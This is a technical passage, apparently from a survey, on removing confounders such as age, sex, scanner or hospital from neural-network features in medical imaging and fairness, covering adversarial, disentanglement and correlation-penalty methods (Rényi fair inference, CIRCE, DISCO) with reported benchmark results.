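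A better optimiser will not help if the two goals contradict each other. In another of Dinsdale and colleagues' experiments, 80% of the younger people were female and 80% of the older people male, and the network had to predict age while removing both sex and scanner. When the sex adversary was trained on everyone, the loss exploded after about five passes through the data. A classifier could still identify the scanner every time, and the age error on UK Biobank was 5.25 years, against 3.45 with no adversary. Training the sex adversary on a subset with equal numbers of men and women at each age kept training stable. Accuracy was then 52% for scanner and 54% for sex, close to chance, and the age error was 3.53 years. Choosing a cohort in which label and confounder are unrelated therefore helps stability as well as accuracy.

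### Several confounders at once

CF-Net's formula allows for several confounders, with one squared correlation for each, but each of Zhao and colleagues' three experiments used only one confounder. To handle more, they suggest giving the adversary several outputs or adding a separate adversary for each confounder. The difficulty is finding the right cohort. If the confounders are independent given the label, each adversary can have its own cohort. Confounders can also interact, for example when a scanner makes older brains look different but not younger ones, and they say handling this needs more work in both theory and practice. Their method also requires knowing and recording every confounder in advance.

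Dinsdale and colleagues removed two confounders together, scanner and sex. When sex was roughly balanced across age and scanner, removing sex as well as scanner information lowered the accuracy of a sex classifier from 96% to 54%, without significantly affecting age prediction. The method also worked when one dataset was 80% male and the other 80% female. But each additional confounder needs its own classifier, two more losses and two more passes through the network per batch. Dinsdale and colleagues expect that with many confounders, the main task would need extra updates to maintain its accuracy.

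## Disentanglement: giving the confounder its own part of the representation

Disentanglement keeps the confounder in the representation but confines it to a latent subspace, a group of feature dimensions reserved for one factor, whereas adversarial training tries to remove it from the features. For a brain scan, some dimensions would hold age and others the disease, and the diagnosis would use only the disease dimensions. This suits networks that also have to reconstruct the image, because they need information about age to reproduce an old brain accurately.

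### The latent-splitting loss

Müller and Berens give the method in a general form. An encoder turns an image into features *z* = (*z*₁, *z*₂). One linear classifier predicts the label from *z*₁ alone, and another predicts the confounder from *z*₂ alone. Training minimises

½(*L*ᵧ(*z*₁) + *L*_c(*z*₂)) + λ*D*(*z*₁, *z*₂),

where *L*ᵧ and *L*_c are the cross-entropy losses of the two classifiers and *D* measures the statistical dependence between the two parts. The label loss makes *z*₁ useful for diagnosis, the confounder loss draws age into *z*₂, and the last term discourages a second copy of age in *z*₁. The weight λ sets the trade-off with accuracy, as in adversarial training. At λ = 0, nothing stops *z*₁ from encoding age as well.

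The methods differ mainly in their choice of *D*. Distance correlation needs no extra network. Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. Like distance correlation, it is zero only when the parts are independent, but it is hard to compute in many dimensions, so an extra network has to estimate it by learning to tell real pairs (*z*₁, *z*₂) from pairs that combine parts from different images. This network is trained to raise the estimate while the encoder is trained to lower it, so training is adversarial again.

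Müller and Berens also test maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. They apply it to the distributions of *z*₁ and *z*₂, but this is a poor measure of dependence. If *z*₂ were an exact copy of *z*₁, the two would be completely dependent, yet their MMD would be zero because their distributions would be the same.

### Fair autoencoders

MMD makes more sense as a comparison between groups of people, which is how *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) used it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. In a variational autoencoder, the code for each input is a probability distribution, and training keeps these distributions close to a standard normal one.

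Louizos and colleagues gave the decoder the recorded confounder *s* along with the code *z*, so storing *s* in *z* is unnecessary and would use up limited capacity. This effect is weak when *s* correlates with the label, because a code that predicts the label also carries information about *s*. They therefore subtracted a penalty from the training objective, equal to β times the MMD between the codes of people with *s* = 0 and those with *s* = 1. They also added the label to the model, since an autoencoder trained without it might discard whatever the label and the confounder share.

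They tested the method on photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, with lighting as the variable to remove. A linear classifier identified the lighting from the raw images 96% of the time and from the codes 56.5% of the time, which is still well above the 20% that guessing would give if the five directions were equally common. Accuracy in recognising the person rose from 78% to 84.6%. On product reviews, with the type of product as the variable to remove, the method predicted sentiment better than Ganin and colleagues' adversarial network in 9 of 12 tests.

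A variational fair autoencoder removes the variables chosen before training. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, wanted one trained encoder from which the user could later drop any set of attributes. Their code has a general part *z* and one dimension *b*ⱼ for each sensitive attribute *a*ⱼ. Training maximises

E[log *p*(*x* | *z*, *b*) + α log *p*(*a* | *b*)] − γ KL(*q*(*z*, *b*) ‖ *q*(*z*)∏*q*(*b*ⱼ)) − KL(*q*(*z*, *b* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*, *b*)),

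where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The four terms reward reconstructing the input, predicting each attribute from its own dimension, keeping all the parts independent of one another, and keeping the code close to a simple prior distribution. To make a prediction that ignores sex and age, the user deletes those two dimensions and trains a classifier on the rest. Nobody needs to know the sex or age of new people, because the encoder works from the input alone.

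This worked well on synthetic images in which an object's shape correlated with its horizontal position. After Creager and colleagues deleted the shape dimension, a classifier for position gave almost the same share of positive answers for each shape and lost little accuracy. The method did less well on real data. On crime statistics for 1,994 neighbourhoods, where the three sensitive attributes correlated with one another, it was usually more accurate than its rivals, but not for every combination of attributes. On photographs of celebrities, for some combinations of attributes, it found no solution with a small gap between groups.

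### Why the confounder needs labels

Both autoencoders need recorded values of the confounder. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, without further assumptions, training an autoencoder to make its dimensions independent cannot ensure that each dimension represents one meaningful factor. Many researchers had hoped that such training would make recorded values unnecessary. Creager and colleagues take the result to mean that inductive biases, which are assumptions built into the model or its training, are needed, and possibly extra supervision too.

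A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose images vary in two independent, normally distributed ways, an age effect *a* and a disease effect *d*, each with variance 1. Now define

*u* = (*a* + *d*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *d*)/√2.

The variables *u* and *v* are also independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and a decoder can recover *a* and *d* from them. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct the images equally well from either pair, and nothing in the images favours *a* and *d*. But *u* and *v* each mix age and disease in equal parts, so deleting one of them would leave half the age effect behind.

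Recorded ages break the tie, because a loss that rewards predicting age from a single dimension favours *a*, which predicts the age effect perfectly, over *u*, which explains only half its variance. Once one dimension holds *a*, the only direction independent of it is *d*. In this example, confounder labels are enough to isolate the disease without any diagnoses, but only because age and disease are independent.

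Disentanglement without labels may still help somewhat. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) compared a wide range of representations and found that greater disentanglement consistently correlated with fairer predictions. It also found that general-purpose representations could produce substantial unfairness even when the target and the sensitive variable were independent.

### EnD: comparing pairs of samples

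EnD, short for "entangling and disentangling", needs no decoder and no separate subspace. Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto (2021), in *EnD*, add a penalty to one layer of an ordinary classifier. They scale each sample's feature vector to length 1 and compute the similarity *g*ᵢⱼ of every pair in the batch, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The penalty has two terms:

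- The disentangling term, *R*⊥, is the average of |*g*ᵢⱼ| over pairs with the same confounder value. Lowering it pushes these samples apart.
- The entangling term, *R*∥, is 1 minus the average of *g*ᵢⱼ over pairs with the same label but different confounder values. Lowering it draws these samples together.

The full loss is *L* + α*R*⊥ + β*R*∥, where *L* is the loss on the main task.

The 1,000 scans from earlier suggest that the entangling term, *R*∥, discourages the shortcut much more than the disentangling term, *R*⊥, does. With ideal features, all ill people share one direction and all healthy people share a perpendicular one. *R*∥ is then 0, but *R*⊥ is still about 0.91, because most older people are ill and therefore have the same features. If the features encode only age group, both terms equal 1. The shortcut therefore raises *R*∥ by 1 but *R*⊥ by only about 0.09.

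The experimental results are consistent with this. Tartaglione and colleagues used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the training images, each digit appeared on its own assigned colour with a probability between 0.990 and 0.999. In the test images, colour was unrelated to the digit.

| Share of training digits with "their" colour | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, EnD |
|---|---|---|
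| 99.0% | 89.1% | 96.0% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 93.9% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 83.7% |
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 52.3% |

In the 99.7% setting, the disentangling term alone reached 45.7% and the entangling term alone 75.4%. But the entangling term, like conditioning on the label, does not work when no samples go against the trend.

The most realistic test used 898 chest X-rays from two Italian hospitals, with COVID-19 as the label and the hospital as the confounder. About two thirds of the first hospital's patients were infected, compared with 29% of the second's.

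| | First hospital, ordinary | First hospital, EnD | Second hospital, ordinary | Second hospital, EnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected patients identified | 70.0% | 68.2% | 52.1% | 68.4% |
| Uninfected patients identified | 59.3% | 76.3% | 87.6% | 84.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.6% | 72.2% | 69.9% | 75.9% |

The ordinary network too often classified patients from the first hospital as infected and patients from the second as uninfected. EnD reduced the gap between the hospitals from 18 percentage points to almost zero for infected patients, and from 28 points to 8 for uninfected ones.

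These gaps are the best available measure of how much hospital information remained in the features, because Tartaglione and colleagues tested predictions and did not probe the features. A probe might still identify a patient's hospital. The features of one hospital's patients could be perpendicular to each other but point in different directions from those of the other hospital's patients, which would make the two hospitals easy to tell apart.

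### Projection-wise disentangling of face shapes

Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Projection-wise Disentangling for Fair and Interpretable Representation Learning*, leave the confounder in the code and look for one direction in the code that is unrelated to it. Their autoencoder compresses a three-dimensional face scan into 32 or 64 numbers, **d**. A learned vector **P** then reduces these to a single score,

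*z*ₚ = **P** · **d** / ‖**P**‖,

and a simple regression predicts the target *t* from this score alone. With confounders *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, the training loss is

*L*_rec + λ(|corr(*z*ₚ, *s*₁)| + … + |corr(*z*ₚ, *s*ₘ)| − η|corr(*z*ₚ, *t*)|),

where *L*_rec is the reconstruction error, λ is 1 and η is 0.5. The correlation terms also train the encoder, which encourages it to arrange the code so that the target and the confounders vary along straight lines. Each additional confounder needs only one more correlation, and scans without any labels can still contribute through the reconstruction error.

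The data came from 9-year-old children in a Dutch population study. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues predicted body-mass index (BMI) from the faces of 4,992 children, with height and sex as confounders. True BMI had a correlation of 0.24 with height. For predicted BMI, the correlation was 0.34 with an uncorrected autoencoder and 0.02 with the projection method. The projection method raised the typical error in BMI from 1.79 to 2.37, which was still lower than BR-Net's 2.50 and the variational fair autoencoder's 2.71.

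A harder experiment tested whether a child's face shows that the mother drank low to moderate amounts of alcohol during pregnancy. Ethnicity was the strongest of the five confounders. *AI-based association analysis for medical imaging using latent-space geometric confounder correction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that 89% of the 755 exposed children were of Western background, against 43% of the 760 others. The table gives results from the 2021 study, and its middle rows show the correlation between the prediction and each confounder.

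| | No correction | Variational fair autoencoder | BR-Net | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for alcohol exposure | 0.768 | 0.572 | 0.563 | 0.579 |
| Ethnicity | 0.430 | 0.076 | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| Mother's smoking | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.032 |
| Mother's age | 0.257 | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| Child's BMI | −0.418 | −0.079 | −0.055 | −0.030 |
| Child's sex | 0.078 | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.044 |
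| Reconstruction error | 0.331 | 0.656 | – | 0.344 |

Most of the apparent ability to detect alcohol exposure seems to have come from the confounders, since all three corrections brought the AUC close to 0.5. Liu and colleagues write that their method left the least confounder information, but BR-Net left less information about ethnicity. The projection method's clearest advantage is in reconstruction, where its error was about half that of the variational fair autoencoder.

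To reconstruct the input well, the full code must also still contain the confounders. Only the score *z*ₚ is corrected, so the method suits studies that need one prediction but is a poor choice for features that other people will reuse. Because the loss uses ordinary correlation, a curved relationship with age can remain unless the researcher adds age squared as another confounder. For the face data in the 2023 study, the squared distance correlation between the score and each confounder was at most 0.02 after correction, so little nonlinear dependence remained.

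### When the label and the confounder are correlated

A penalty on dependence works badly when disease and confounder are strongly correlated, which is when correction is most needed. In the 1,000 scans, suppose *z*₁ holds the true diagnosis and *z*₂ the true age group. This is the ideal split, and both classifiers are perfect. But diagnosis and age group agree 95% of the time, so the distance correlation between the two parts is 0.9 and the total loss is 0.9λ. If *z*₁ were empty, the penalty would be zero and the classification loss would be 0.347, half of 0.693. An empty *z*₁ therefore has a lower loss than a perfect one for any λ above about 0.39. Emptying *z*₂ instead gives the same loss and would leave *z*₁ free to encode age.

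Rebalancing avoids this conflict, which may be why the best models in Müller and Berens' benchmark combined it with disentanglement.

For a single score, the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues gives the exact limit. If *z*ₚ is uncorrelated with the confounder *c*, then

|corr(*z*ₚ, *t*)| ≤ √(1 − corr²(*t*, *c*)).

They checked this on 8,000 images of grey circles, with brightness as the target and radius as the confounder. The correlation between brightness and radius was −0.668, so any score uncorrelated with radius can have a correlation of at most 0.744 with brightness. The score's correlation with brightness (ignoring the sign) was 0.992 without correction and 0.743 with it. The typical error in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.020 to 0.092. A circle's brightness is visible whatever its size, so this loss did not come from giving up a shortcut. CF-Net is subject to the same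 limit and reached 0.732 on the same images.

Correcting the score can also make it depend on radius in new data, even if the correction was perfect on the training data. If the code represents brightness and radius linearly, the only score uncorrelated with radius is brightness minus the part that radius predicts, which in standardised units is brightness + 0.668 × radius. Of two equally bright circles, the larger therefore gets the higher score. In new data where brightness and radius were unrelated, this score would have a correlation of 0.56 with radius.

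This matters less for the association studies Liu and colleagues have in mind, which test whether a link remains within one population after adjustment. It would matter a great deal for a diagnostic network moved to another hospital.

A large fall in performance need not come from this limit, however. In the 2023 study, Liu and colleagues also predicted a general measure of cognitive ability from the brain scans of older adults. Correcting for age, sex and education reduced the score's correlation with cognition from 0.48 to 0.03. Age and cognition had a correlation of −0.51, so adjusting for age alone would have allowed a correlation of up to 0.86. The features seem to have carried little information about cognition beyond what age, sex and education already gave.

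### Separating disease, covariates and individual variation

A framework from 2026 avoids the conflict by dropping the dependence penalty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability*, present MedIDL (Medical Imaging Disentanglement Learning), which splits the features into three parts. An encoder suited to the type of image produces 64 numbers, and three small networks, or heads, each turn these into 64 more:

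- The disease head feeds a classifier, which learns from the diagnoses with the usual cross-entropy loss.
- The covariate head has to reproduce how similar people are in age, sex and scanning site.
- The individual head has its outputs rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within each batch, and is meant to absorb the remaining differences between people.

A decoder then reconstructs the input from all three parts. The total loss is *L*_sup + *L*_cov + 0.6*L*_rec, for diagnosis, covariates and reconstruction.

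For the covariate loss, Zhang and colleagues scale age to run from 0 to 1 and define the similarity of two people as 1 minus the difference between their scaled ages. Two people at 0.3 and 0.5 have a similarity of 0.8. For sex and site, the similarity is 1 if two people match and 0 otherwise. The loss is the average squared difference between these values and the similarities of the corresponding features. This lets the features follow a curved path as age rises, whereas ordinary regression assumes a straight line.

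They evaluated MedIDL on seven datasets, two of which came from the same people.

| Condition and type of image | People | Mean age, patients / controls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD, functional MRI | 480 | 11.5 / 12.1 | 65.2% |
| Schizophrenia, functional MRI | 327 | 24.8 / 24.9 | 70.0% |
| Schizophrenia, diffusion MRI | 327 | 24.8 / 24.9 | 73.4% |
| Age-related hearing loss, functional MRI (three classes) | 396 | 63.2 / 63.1 | 86.2% |
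| Parkinson's disease, diffusion MRI | 193 | 61.3 / 59.5 | 74.5% |
| Mild cognitive impairment, structural MRI | 439 | 76.5 / 73.7 | 85.7% |
| Tuberculosis, chest X-ray | 504 | 33.7 / 33.4 | 87.6% |

MedIDL had the highest accuracy on every dataset, but its lead over the best competitor was small, ranging from 1.25 points for cognitive impairment to 3.33 for schizophrenia on diffusion MRI, while the standard deviation across the five test folds was between 3 and 4 points. The Parkinson's result is also less impressive because 152 of the 193 people were patients, so labelling everyone ill would be correct 78.8% of the time.

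Higher accuracy is weak evidence of reduced confounding here, because the test folds came from the same cohorts as the training data and any shortcut learned in training would still have worked. Patients and controls were also close in age in most of the datasets, so there was little confounding by age to remove. Sex was a more serious confounder in the ADHD data, where 71% of the patients were male, compared with 49% of the controls.

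Zhang and colleagues tested the separation more directly by plotting rank correlations between how similar people were in each part of the features and how similar they were in age, sex and site. In all seven datasets, each covariate was strongly correlated only with the features meant for it. Like distance correlation, though, this check could miss age information held in just a few of the 64 dimensions.

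The design allows such a leak because all three heads read the same 64 numbers and the loss does not penalise dependence between their outputs. If age helps to predict the diagnosis, the disease head can lower its loss by using age, and the copy of age in the covariate head does not prevent this.

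## Correlation penalties: Rényi fair inference and DISCO

Training with a correlation penalty minimises *L* + λ*R*, where *L* is the loss on the main task, λ is a weight and *R* measures the statistical dependence between the confounder and the network's features or predictions. The network doesn't have to reserve part of its representation for the confounder, and if *R* can be calculated from a formula, there is no second network to train. The results depend largely on the choice of *R*, which has to detect nonlinear as well as linear relationships from the few dozen or few hundred samples in a batch.

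### Maximal correlation

The simplest choice for *R* is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but it misses curved relationships, such as the earlier one in which a feature was high in the youngest and oldest of three equal age groups. If the groups are coded as *c* = −1, 0 and 1 and the feature is *F* = *c*², then *c* averages zero, so the covariance of *c* and *F* is the average of *c*³, which is (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0. The penalty is therefore zero even though the confounder fully determines the feature.

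The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi maximal correlation avoids this by transforming both variables before correlating them:

ρ_R(*A*, *B*) = sup E[*f*(*A*)*g*(*B*)],

where the supremum is over all functions *f* and *g* for which *f*(*A*) and *g*(*B*) have mean 0 and variance 1. In the example, *g* can square the confounder, which makes it identical to the feature, so ρ_R is 1. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only when the two variables are independent.

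Searching over all functions sounds impossible, but for variables with a finite number of values it takes only a small matrix calculation:

1. Make a table of the joint probabilities P(*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ).
2. Divide each entry by √(P(*a*ᵢ)P(*b*ⱼ)).
3. Find the singular values of the resulting matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. The second largest is ρ_R.

The largest singular value is always 1. It corresponds to constant functions, which agree trivially and which the mean-zero condition excludes.

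Diagnosis and age group in the 1,000 scans agree 95% of the time, and each has two equally common values. The joint probabilities are 0.475 for the two matching combinations and 0.025 for the other two. Dividing by √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 gives

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ill | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The singular values are 0.95 + 0.05 = 1 and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the maximal correlation is the second of these, 0.9. It equals the ordinary correlation here because any function of a two-valued variable is linear.

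Maximal correlation is stricter than distance correlation, since dcor² was only about 0.32 in the example with three age groups. A feature that flags the 1% of people scanned on one rare machine has a maximal correlation of 1 with the scanner, even if it doesn't distinguish between the machines used for the other 99%. The measure is therefore good at detecting confounder information that concerns only a few people, but chance patterns in small samples can easily inflate it.

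### How Rényi fair inference works

Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019), in *Rényi Fair Inference*, use the squared maximal correlation as a penalty. They designed the method for protected variables such as gender, and they penalise the network's predictions, not its hidden features. With *Ŷ* for the predicted class and *S* for the protected variable, the objective is

min over θ of E[*L*] + λρ_R²(*Ŷ*, *S*).

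Because ρ_R is a maximum over functions, this is a min-max problem, as in adversarial training. But when *S* has a finite number of values, the second singular vector of the table solves the inner maximisation exactly. Each iteration computes that vector and then takes one gradient step on the network's weights.

If *S* is a yes-or-no variable, the inner step is even simpler. Apart from its sign, only one function of *S* has mean 0 and variance 1, so only the function of the predictions is left to find. The result is

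ρ_R² = 1 − γ / (P(*S* = 1)P(*S* = 0)),

where γ is the smallest mean squared error with which one can predict *S* from the predicted class. The denominator is the variance of *S*, so ρ_R² is the share of that variance which the predictions explain. BR-Net's best possible adversary would get the same score from the same inputs. BR-Net has to train a network to approximate that adversary, whereas here the best guess is simply the share of people with *S* = 1 in each predicted class. For a perfect diagnosis of the 1,000 scans, 95% of the people predicted to be ill are older, and 5% of those predicted to be healthy. This gives γ = 0.0475, and ρ_R² = 1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81.

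The exact inner step also allows a convergence guarantee. Baharlouei and colleagues prove that the gradient falls to a size ε within a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁴ in general, and to 1/ε² for a binary variable. The faster rate matches the best possible guarantee for general non-convex training, so the penalty does not worsen the guaranteed rate in the binary case. The proof assumes smooth functions, updates that use the whole training set, and, for the faster rate, predicted probabilities that stay above some minimum. It does not guarantee that training finds the best solution or that the correlation reaches zero.

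### Demographic parity and equalised odds

The objective above enforces demographic parity, the fairness criterion that predictions be independent of the protected variable. This is marginal independence applied to predictions. To enforce equalised odds, which is conditional independence given the true label, Baharlouei and colleagues replace the penalty with

λ Σ_y ρ_R²(*Ŷ*, *S* | *Y* = *y*),

which computes the correlation separately among people with each true label. They also consider equality of opportunity, which for a yes-or-no prediction can mean requiring equal rates of correct positive predictions across groups.

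In the 1,000 scans, this choice can determine whether a perfect diagnosis has the lowest total loss. Under demographic parity, a perfect diagnosis has a penalty of 0.81λ. A network that gives everyone a 50% chance of being ill has no penalty and a cross-entropy loss of 0.693, so its total loss is lower than the perfect network's when λ is above about 0.86. Under equalised odds, the perfect diagnosis has a total loss of zero for every λ, while the age-only rule has a penalty of 2λ because age determines its predictions among both the ill and the healthy.

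### Accuracy and fairness on census, bank and credit data

The main test used Adult, a dataset of census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected variable. Baharlouei and colleagues measured demographic parity by p%, the lower group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the higher group's. They trained a small neural network with 12 hidden units, in batches of 128:

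| | p% | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.49% | 85.33% | 731 s |
| Rényi penalty | 80.42% | 83.34% | 915 s |

The penalty removed most of the gap between the groups, at a cost of two percentage points in accuracy and 25% more training time. Deleting gender from the inputs is not a substitute, since a logistic regression trained without it was still heavily biased. (The paper gives that model's p% as 31.49% too, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.)

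Baharlouei and colleagues also trained logistic regressions on Adult under equality of opportunity. As λ rose from 0 to 1,000, the difference in true positive rate between men and women fell almost to zero, while error increased slightly. At a given level of fairness, the method was more accurate than four earlier methods.

In other experiments, "Rényi Fair Inference" compared the Rényi penalty with Pearson correlation and with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares samples using a similarity function called a kernel. The experiments used a dataset on whether a bank's clients would subscribe to a deposit, a German dataset of 1,000 credit customers, and Adult. The Rényi penalty reduced accuracy less than the other two, which usually could not improve fairness beyond a certain point, however large λ was.

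The researchers attribute this to nonlinear dependence that Pearson correlation and HSIC do not capture. That explanation is plausible where they combined two attributes, such as gender and race. It cannot fully explain the results for a single binary attribute and binary predictions, where maximal correlation equals the absolute Pearson correlation. The Pearson penalty probably did worse there because it acts on the classifier's continuous score, and two groups can have the same average score but differ in how many people score above the cut-off. With a suitable kernel, HSIC can detect every kind of dependence, though Baharlouei and colleagues argue that this may require too much computation.

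### CIRCE: conditioning on a continuous label

Computing a correlation separately for each label does not work for a continuous label such as bone age. CF-Net grouped children with similar bone ages, but regression can also estimate what the label explains. *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Casolo, Muandet and colleagues, 2022) uses a penalty based on HSCIC, a conditional version of HSIC. HSCIC requires regressing both the features and the confounder on the label. Because the features change during training, their regression must be recomputed in every batch, with few samples.

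Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, found a way to do the regression only once. Their penalty, CIRCE (Conditional Independence Regression Covariance), relies on a mathematical result that the features *F* are independent of the confounder *c* given the label *y* if and only if

E[*g*(*F*)(*h*(*c*, *y*) − E[*h*(*c*, *y*) | *y*])] = 0

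for all functions *g* and *h* with finite variance. The term in the inner brackets is a residual, the part of the confounder that the label does not explain. It does not involve the features, so one can fit the regression before training the network.

In the example of the 1,000 scans, age group is coded as 0 or 1, and its expected value is 0.95 among the ill and 0.05 among the healthy. The residual is therefore 0.05 for an older ill person and −0.95 for a younger one. A feature equal to the true diagnosis has zero covariance with the residuals, because they average zero within each diagnosis. A feature equal to age group has a covariance of 0.0475 with them, so the penalty discourages it.

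CIRCE uses kernels to cover a very large set of functions at once. For a batch of *B* samples, the penalty is

1/(*B*(*B* − 1)) Σ *K*_F(*i*, *j*) *K*_y(*i*, *j*) *R*(*i*, *j*),

where the sum runs over pairs of samples, *K*_F and *K*_y measure how similar the two samples' features and labels are, and *R* is the product of their residuals. The penalty is large when people with similar features and labels also deviate in the same direction from the confounder value that their labels predict. With a sufficiently rich kernel, the population value is zero only under conditional independence. In favourable conditions, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*B* + 1/*M*^(1/4), where *M* is the number of samples set aside for the regression. *M* can be much larger than a batch.

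Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with HSCIC and with the generalised covariance measure (GCM), which correlates simpler residuals of the features and the confounder. In the simplest synthetic test, a network without a penalty had a mean squared error of 0.0002, but its predictions varied with the confounder (variance 0.18). All three penalties cut this variance to less than 0.00001 and raised the error to about 0.2. With a 20-dimensional label, HSCIC failed completely, and GCM lost more accuracy than CIRCE.

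An image experiment then reproduced the problem with squared variables. The network had to predict an object's vertical position, *y*. The object's horizontal position was *y* + α*c*², where *c* was a recorded random variable, symmetric around zero. Because α was small, the network could use the horizontal position as a shortcut. GCM did poorly because *c* is uncorrelated with *c*². CIRCE did best, followed by HSCIC. On photographs of faces, where the task was to estimate the camera angle regardless of lighting, CIRCE's advantage over HSCIC was small.

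### The causal model behind DISCO

Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025) aim for the same conditional independence in *DISCO* but derive it from a causal diagram, the standard anti-causal model. "Anti-causal" means the network predicts a cause from its effect. For example, a disease changes the brain, and the network infers the disease from a scan. In the diagram, the label can be connected to the image through a direct effect, mediators, or non-causal associations created by confounders or sample selection. They assume that only the direct effect is useful.

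Kavak and colleagues use existing work on causal fairness to divide the difference between a network's predictions for two labels into direct, indirect and spurious parts. In the 1,000 scans, the age-only rule labels 95% of ill people and 5% of healthy people as ill, a difference of 90 percentage points. Giving someone the disease without changing their age would not change the rule's prediction, so the direct effect is zero and all 90 points are spurious. Kavak and colleagues prove that if predictions are independent of the mediators and confounders given the label, the indirect and spurious parts are zero. The direct effect is then the same for all values of those variables.

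As with CF-Net, this requires a record of every relevant variable. The model also treats mediators as unwanted, which would be wrong for the faster brain ageing in the HIV example. Kavak and colleagues discuss relaxing this assumption when some mediated effects are worth keeping.

### Estimating conditional distance correlation

DISCO penalises conditional distance correlation, which is the distance correlation between predictions and confounder at each value of the label, averaged over the labels. Under mild conditions, it is zero only if the two are independent given the label. For continuous labels, the estimator treats people with similar labels as if they had the same one. Around each person *i*, it gives every person *k* in the batch a weight

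*w*ᵢₖ = *K*((*y*ᵢ − *y*ₖ)/*h*) / Σₗ *K*((*y*ᵢ − *y*ₗ)/*h*),

where *K* is a bell-shaped function and *h*, the bandwidth, determines how quickly the weight falls as labels differ. Let *a*ₖₗ be the distance between the predictions for *k* and *l*, and *b*ₖₗ the distance between their confounder values. The squared distance covariance around person *i* is then

*V*ᵢ = Σ *w*ᵢₖ*w*ᵢₗ*a*ₖₗ*b*ₖₗ + (Σ *w*ᵢₖ*w*ᵢₗ*a*ₖₗ)(Σ *w*ᵢₖ*w*ᵢₗ*b*ₖₗ) − 2Σ *w*ᵢₖ*w*ᵢₗ*w*ᵢₘ*a*ₖₗ*b*ₖₘ,

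with each sum over all the indices other than *i*. The estimator scales this value as in ordinary distance correlation and averages the results over the reference people *i*.

If the bandwidth is very wide, everyone gets the same weight and the penalty becomes ordinary distance correlation, which penalises even a perfect diagnosis. With labels coded 0 and 1 and a Gaussian *K*, a bandwidth of 1 still gives a person with the other diagnosis 61% of the weight of someone with the same diagnosis, while a bandwidth of 0.1 gives them almost none. If the label is continuous, too narrow a bandwidth leaves each person with almost no one to be compared with.

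The 2025 version of DISCO needed memory proportional to the cube of the batch size *n*. For the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Kavak and colleagues developed two estimators that need less memory. DISCOₘ uses only *m* randomly chosen reference people. sDISCO ("single-shot DISCO") uses everyone, but first computes the weighted average distance from each person to the others, then reuses these averages in the triple sum. The result is exactly the same, but the largest table has *n*² entries instead of *n*³. For a batch of 1,024 at standard precision, this reduces the table from 4.3 gigabytes to 4.2 megabytes.

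The computation still grows with *n*³, but it consists of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. On a 24-gigabyte card, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 29.1 seconds with sDISCO at a batch size of 1,024, compared with 28.3 for CIRCE and 29.5 for HSCIC. DISCOₘ ran out of memory at a batch size of 768.

### DISCO against seven baselines

Kavak and colleagues tested DISCO on six datasets, all with biased training data:

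- **dSprites:** predict the vertical position of a shape when its horizontal position is correlated with it.
- **Blob:** predict the brightness of one spot when a second spot has similar brightness.
- **YaleB:** classify the direction a face is turned, with the direction of the light as the confounder.
- **FairFace:** classify sex from photographs, with skin tone as the confounder.
- **Waterbirds:** distinguish land birds from water birds when 90% appear on the matching background.
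- **MNLI:** decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, when words such as "never" are correlated with the answer.

Three of the baselines can handle continuous confounders: CIRCE, HSCIC and an adversarial network with gradient reversal. The other four need categorical confounders. Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, where a group is a combination of label and confounder value. Conditional MMD compares the predictions for different groups with the same label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every group. Fishr makes the variance of the gradients similar across groups.

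Higher values in the table are better. The first two columns show *R*², the share of the target's variance that the network predicts. The next three show balanced accuracy, and the last shows accuracy in the worst group. The test data were unbiased, except for MNLI.

| Method | dSprites | Blob | YaleB | FairFace | Waterbirds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.417 | 0.281 | 0.607 | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.616 |
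| DISCOₘ | 0.688 | 0.759 | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.751 |
| sDISCO, with coding error | 0.619 | 0.788 | 0.694 | 0.854 | 0.863 | 0.730 |
| Adversarial | 0.467 | 0.647 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.845 | 0.356 |
| CIRCE | 0.606 | 0.748 | 0.681 | 0.822 | 0.894 | 0.516 |
| HSCIC | 0.568 | 0.470 | 0.708 | 0.748 | 0.853 | 0.716 |
| Group DRO | – | – | – | 0.840 | 0.865 | 0.755 |
| Conditional MMD | – | – | – | 0.824 | 0.853 | 0.627 |
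| IRM | – | – | – | 0.821 | 0.858 | 0.738 |
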